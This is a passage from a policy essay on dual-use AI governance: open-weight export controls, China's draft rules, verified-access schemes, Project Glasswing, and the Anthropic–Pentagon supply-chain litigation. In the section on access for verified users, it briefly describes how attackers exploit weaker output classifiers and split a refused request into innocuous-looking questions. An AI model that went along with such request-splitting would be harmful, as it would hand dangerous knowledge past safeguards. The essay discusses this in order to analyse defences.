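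Extending export controls to open weights would not solve that. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would defeat the main purpose of open access and do little about domestic misuse. Multilateral export control standards are also open to interpretation when applied to AI models, according to SIPRI.

### The arguments of 2026

The debate became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). This weakened the old assurance that open models were well behind closed ones, though it did not show that Kimi K3 could match Fable 5 at hacking,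 the ability that prompted the US order a month earlier.

Some American officials considered stopping US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the US military's reliance on open-source software among the benefits of openness.

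A ban on using Chinese models would not address either objection, because the Chinese army would still have the models and a criminal planning a cyberattack would be unlikely to obey the ban. A Tech Policy Press article describes the proposed restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, which is as much a commercial grievance as a security one. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of both open and closed models should reduce foreseeable risks.

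MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, similarly proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, including Chinese ones. Testing addresses misuse, where the developer's nationality doesn't matter, but it would do little to prevent a foreign army from using the models.

Anthropic denied that it had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), the company proposes tighter export controls on chips, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The chip controls are mainly aimed at rival states and the safety tests at misuse, so Anthropic at least proposes different measures for different dangers. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour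 large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

#### Where export controls could still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80, so running one copy requires at least 18 H100s, far below the threshold of roughly 760 in the November rule on data centres.

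Chip controls therefore cannot keep a determined foreign army from running a single copy, but they could make it harder to run thousands of copies or train a better model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report an estimate by leading Chinese AI founders that a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. This estimate supports using chip controls against a rival state, though not against criminals at home.

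The Commerce Department could also put a developer on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the listed company. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that the department was almost certain to list some Chinese technology companies. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but would not remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

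#### Free speech and the form of a ban

Requiring a license to publish weights would address both objections, because it would apply before the weights reached anyone. But it might be unconstitutional in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

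The debate has a precedent in export control. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, holding that the export licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the judges settled the question. Weights are harder to defend as speech, since people can read source code but learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. Courts have long required systems that license speech to have features such as quick decisions and prompt judicial review. These features would be useful in licensing weights even if weights are not speech, though quick decisions are difficult if testing a model for biological risks takes months.

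Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what form a ban on open-weight models would take, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on whom the ban targets. A ban on publishing would cover only developers within the government's jurisdiction. A ban on hosting would remove models from the main download sites. This might deter casual misuse, but copies would remain elsewhere. Enforcing a ban on possession would require searching private computers. None of these bans would stop a foreign army from using weights it had already downloaded.

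#### China's draft controls

China has similar worries about its own models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on its owner's servers. The US order on Anthropic's models in June did nearly the opposite by restricting foreigners' access to hosted models, while American law did not restrict published weights.

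*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. It mainly discusses AI sovereignty, which is separate from both objections. A country or company that relies on Chinese open models may get no new ones. It can keep the models it has already downloaded, which is safer than depending on an API that a foreign government can cut off.

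### One decision about two dangers

Published weights are available to armies and criminals as well as students. One release can therefore raise the risks of both military and malicious use, and whoever decides on it has to weigh them together. Separate assessments could miss that two moderate risks, neither of which would justify withholding a model, might together outweigh its benefits. A combined term such as "dual-use foundation model" is less of a problem here than in an export rule, because the decision is whether to publish at all, and no one has to sort the users.

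The two meanings still need separate evidence. ChatBIT should not count as evidence that novices can make weapons, and a test with novices cannot show whether an army has gained an advantage. Military use can also be a benefit or a harm, depending on who is judging. An American official might count use by the Pentagon as a benefit and use by the Chinese army as a harm, and a Chinese official would do the reverse, but both should count help for a lone poisoner as a harm.

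Some proposals would replace the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base a model's openness on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Cheung and Wang see China moving towards its own tiered system, with free release for basic capabilities, security reviews for frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive models. Restricting a model to domestic use might keep it from foreign armies, but criminals in China could still use it.

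Withholding the weights altogether guards against both dangers, provided that nobody steals them and no other developer publishes an equivalent. But supporters of openness argue that open weights speed up the development of AI systems and the software built on them, as Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports. Withholding new models also would not prevent misuse of Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

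## Rules against misuse and the place of military users

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose whom to serve and which requests to refuse. Most developers and AI researchers frame those choices in terms of harm. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that the leading companies routinely try to limit misuse "for political, criminal and violent purposes". It defines misuse as deliberate use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful.

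In this benign–malign sense, even a single question can be dual use. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. A filter that reads only the text must refuse both people or answer both. Reading the rest of the conversation helps little, because anyone can claim to design vaccines. An attacker can also split a request that the model would refuse, such as how to hide a virus from the immune system, into several ordinary-looking questions.

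### Access for verified users

Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, proposes that developers refuse such "grey-zone" requests by default but answer them for users who have passed a check. The scheme has four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk. In pathogen biology, basic facts might be low risk, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR moderate, and viral surface proteins high.
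2. The developer chooses a check for each category, such as proof of identity for moderate risk and a biosafety certificate for high risk. Low-risk material stays open to everyone.
3. While the model is generating an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. The system looks up the user's credentials. It then releases the answer or refuses and names the missing credential. In borderline cases it can log the exchange and hold the answer for review.

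The third step is the hardest technically. Developers already run separate classifiers that check a model's output, but these are sometimes less capable than the model, and attackers exploit the gap. Wybitul makes an untested suggestion to store each category of knowledge in its own module inside the model. An attacker who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would lose the knowledge too.

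Identity checks look cheap, at less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. But the burden would be uneven, since a virologist might need clearance for most of a day's questions.

A passport shows who someone is, and a biosafety certificate shows that an institution has trained or vetted them, but neither shows why they are asking. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed every check. Verification can still deter people who don't want their name attached to a request, and it gives investigators a record if something goes wrong. That record also creates a risk of surveillance, as Wybitul acknowledges, and researchers in countries without equivalent certificates could lose access.

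These checks also do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. A vaccine researcher at an army laboratory could hold the same certificate as one at a university and get the same answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent misuse, because both researchers want the answer in order to protect people.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was much better at hacking than earlier models. It offered the model to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing.

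In cybersecurity, as in research on pathogens, attack and defence start the same way, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair or exploit it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a real improvement in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that evidence, a general release might have helped attackers more than defenders, although defenders also write attack code to show that a flaw is serious. Glasswing gave defenders a head start. But membership, like a biosafety certificate, shows only that an organisation has a good reason to want access, and doesn't show what it does with the model.

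Anthropic did not exclude military users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company later gave government partners access to Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The agency is part of the Defense Department. Its work includes protecting American networks and spying on foreign ones, and an outsider would struggle to tell which of the two the model was being used for.

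Glasswing was for protective work, but Anthropic did not treat every offensive use as misuse. By January 2026, its terms for Pentagon customers allowed offensive cyber operations.

### Commercial models in surveillance and targeting

Rules aimed at criminals and terrorists can overlook armies. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this has happened with foundation models. They use "dual use" in the civil–military sense, and criticise policymakers for concentrating on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while neglecting intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies already use AI and civilians' lives are at stake.

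Khlaaf and colleagues base their argument on personal data, which developers of commercial models scrape from the web or buy from data brokers to use in training. Companies collected much of this data to target advertisements or rank posts, but it can also help an army identify and find people. Outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model by querying it, so keeping the weights secret does not reliably keep the data from a hostile army. Neither do rules based on how much computing power a developer used. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, and say it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models altogether.

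They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems used in Gaza that they link to a significant civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none is a foundation model and present them as a precedent. Their examples involving foundation models include a proposal to use images from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers interpret battlefields, and a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. These examples show that people were promoting military uses of foundation models by 2024, but not that personal data inside a commercial model had put anyone on a target list. An army could also buy the same data directly from a broker, so removing it from training sets would eliminate only one source.

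The focus on biological weapons is also less misplaced than they suggest. Wybitul cites a 2025 study which found that frontier models had more tacit knowledge than 94 per cent of expert virologists.

A defence ministry would reply that defence is a legitimate purpose, that watching an invading army protects the people in its path, and that better identification of targets could spare bystanders. This is a good answer to anyone who considers military use harmful in itself. It does not answer the complaint about errors, because a system that picks out the wrong person kills an innocent person even in a just war. It also does not address the worry about hostile armies, which people who think their own country's defence is legitimate have particular reason to share. The reply therefore supports letting armies use commercial models, but not exempting targeting from strict tests.

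### Where the civil–military line leaves gaps

International talks on AI mostly keep civilian and military matters apart. In a report SIPRI published in November 2025, Boulanin and colleagues describe how the weaponisation of civilian AI gets little attention in either set of talks. The negotiations that led to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact largely left it out because military uses were beyond their scope. Talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, have concentrated on AI developed for armed forces.

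Suppose a militia adapts a commercial image-recognition model to guide its drones. Diplomats in the first group could call this a military problem, while those in the second could say it began with a civilian product.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a case of misuse is military or civilian. Just before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread online in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The clip suited Russian interests, but no one has firmly established that Russia was directly involved. A forum limited to either military or civilian matters would have to settle Russia's role before taking up the case, while a forum concerned with harm could start with the recording.

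Boulanin and colleagues recommend that developers look for such dangers, whatever their source, while building a system. But the smaller companies they consulted commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. The Act applies to a face-recognition system that a firm sells to both the police and the army, but not to a version it makes for the army alone, even if the software is nearly identical.

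The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow, so a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for policing. The exclusion's legal basis is that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states, which has little to do with whether military AI is harmful. Lawmakers also considered international law a better framework for defence. The laws of war bind armies but lack the Act's detailed requirements on data quality and record-keeping.

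In both examples, officials use "dual use" or "military" consistently enough. The gaps arise because they apply a strict civil–military distinction to systems that can easily move between civil and military use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public dispute about military users began with a contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce either limit technically because it had no direct view of what the military did with the model.

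In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made possible things that existing law was not written to address.

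The Pentagon objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to one of its limits if officials called for permission in real time. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Even so, a commander might reasonably hesitate to depend on software whose maker could object during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government.

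On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

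Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the laws provide different routes for judicial review, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in late March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

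The final rulings, on 27 August and 25 September, had opposite outcomes. The table is based on the California order and, for the D.C. Circuit, on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
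| **What counts as a risk** | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| **Anthropic's control over Claude** | It cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it | It shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon needs new versions |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish public criticism, which violates the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
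| **Lack of advance notice** | Violated the company's right to due process | Permissible because the matter was urgent |
| **Result** | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The two readings of the statutes are compatible. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The conflict is over the government's motive.

The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that Michael, in his memorandum justifying the designation, complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government also kept discussing Mythos with the company, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

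The D.C. Circuit relied on the sequence of events, which Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only when contract negotiations broke down. This sequence is good evidence that the refusal triggered the designation. It explains less well why Hegseth ordered contractors to end even their non-military dealings with Anthropic, an order Lin held he had no authority to give.

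The majority in Washington held that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" in the law meant deceptive and subversive acts, and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

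On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in place.

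#### Who decides which uses are acceptable

Both sides in this dispute accept that defence is a legitimate purpose, so calling a use "military" does not settle their argument. Anthropic had already agreed to intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. One of its two limits covers mass surveillance of Americans, which the FBI or another civilian agency could also carry out. Its objection to autonomous weapons was largely about reliability, so a better model might overcome it. Boulanin and colleagues would class an unreliable weapon as a risk of accidents rather than misuse.

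The parties also disagree about who should decide what counts as misuse. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as use that a technology's creators would find harmful. Under that definition, Anthropic's view counts, and using Llama for American defence work stopped being misuse as soon as Meta changed its terms. The Pentagon's standard, "all lawful uses", leaves the limits to Congress and the courts, with military lawyers interpreting them from day to day. One argument for this standard is that voters can remove a government but not Amodei. But the law may permit something only because nobody foresaw it, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

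Either side could have refused to do business with the other. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing in May that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Thayer agrees that a company may turn down the government's business. The remaining dispute in court is whether the Pentagon may also label a company a security risk for insisting on limits.
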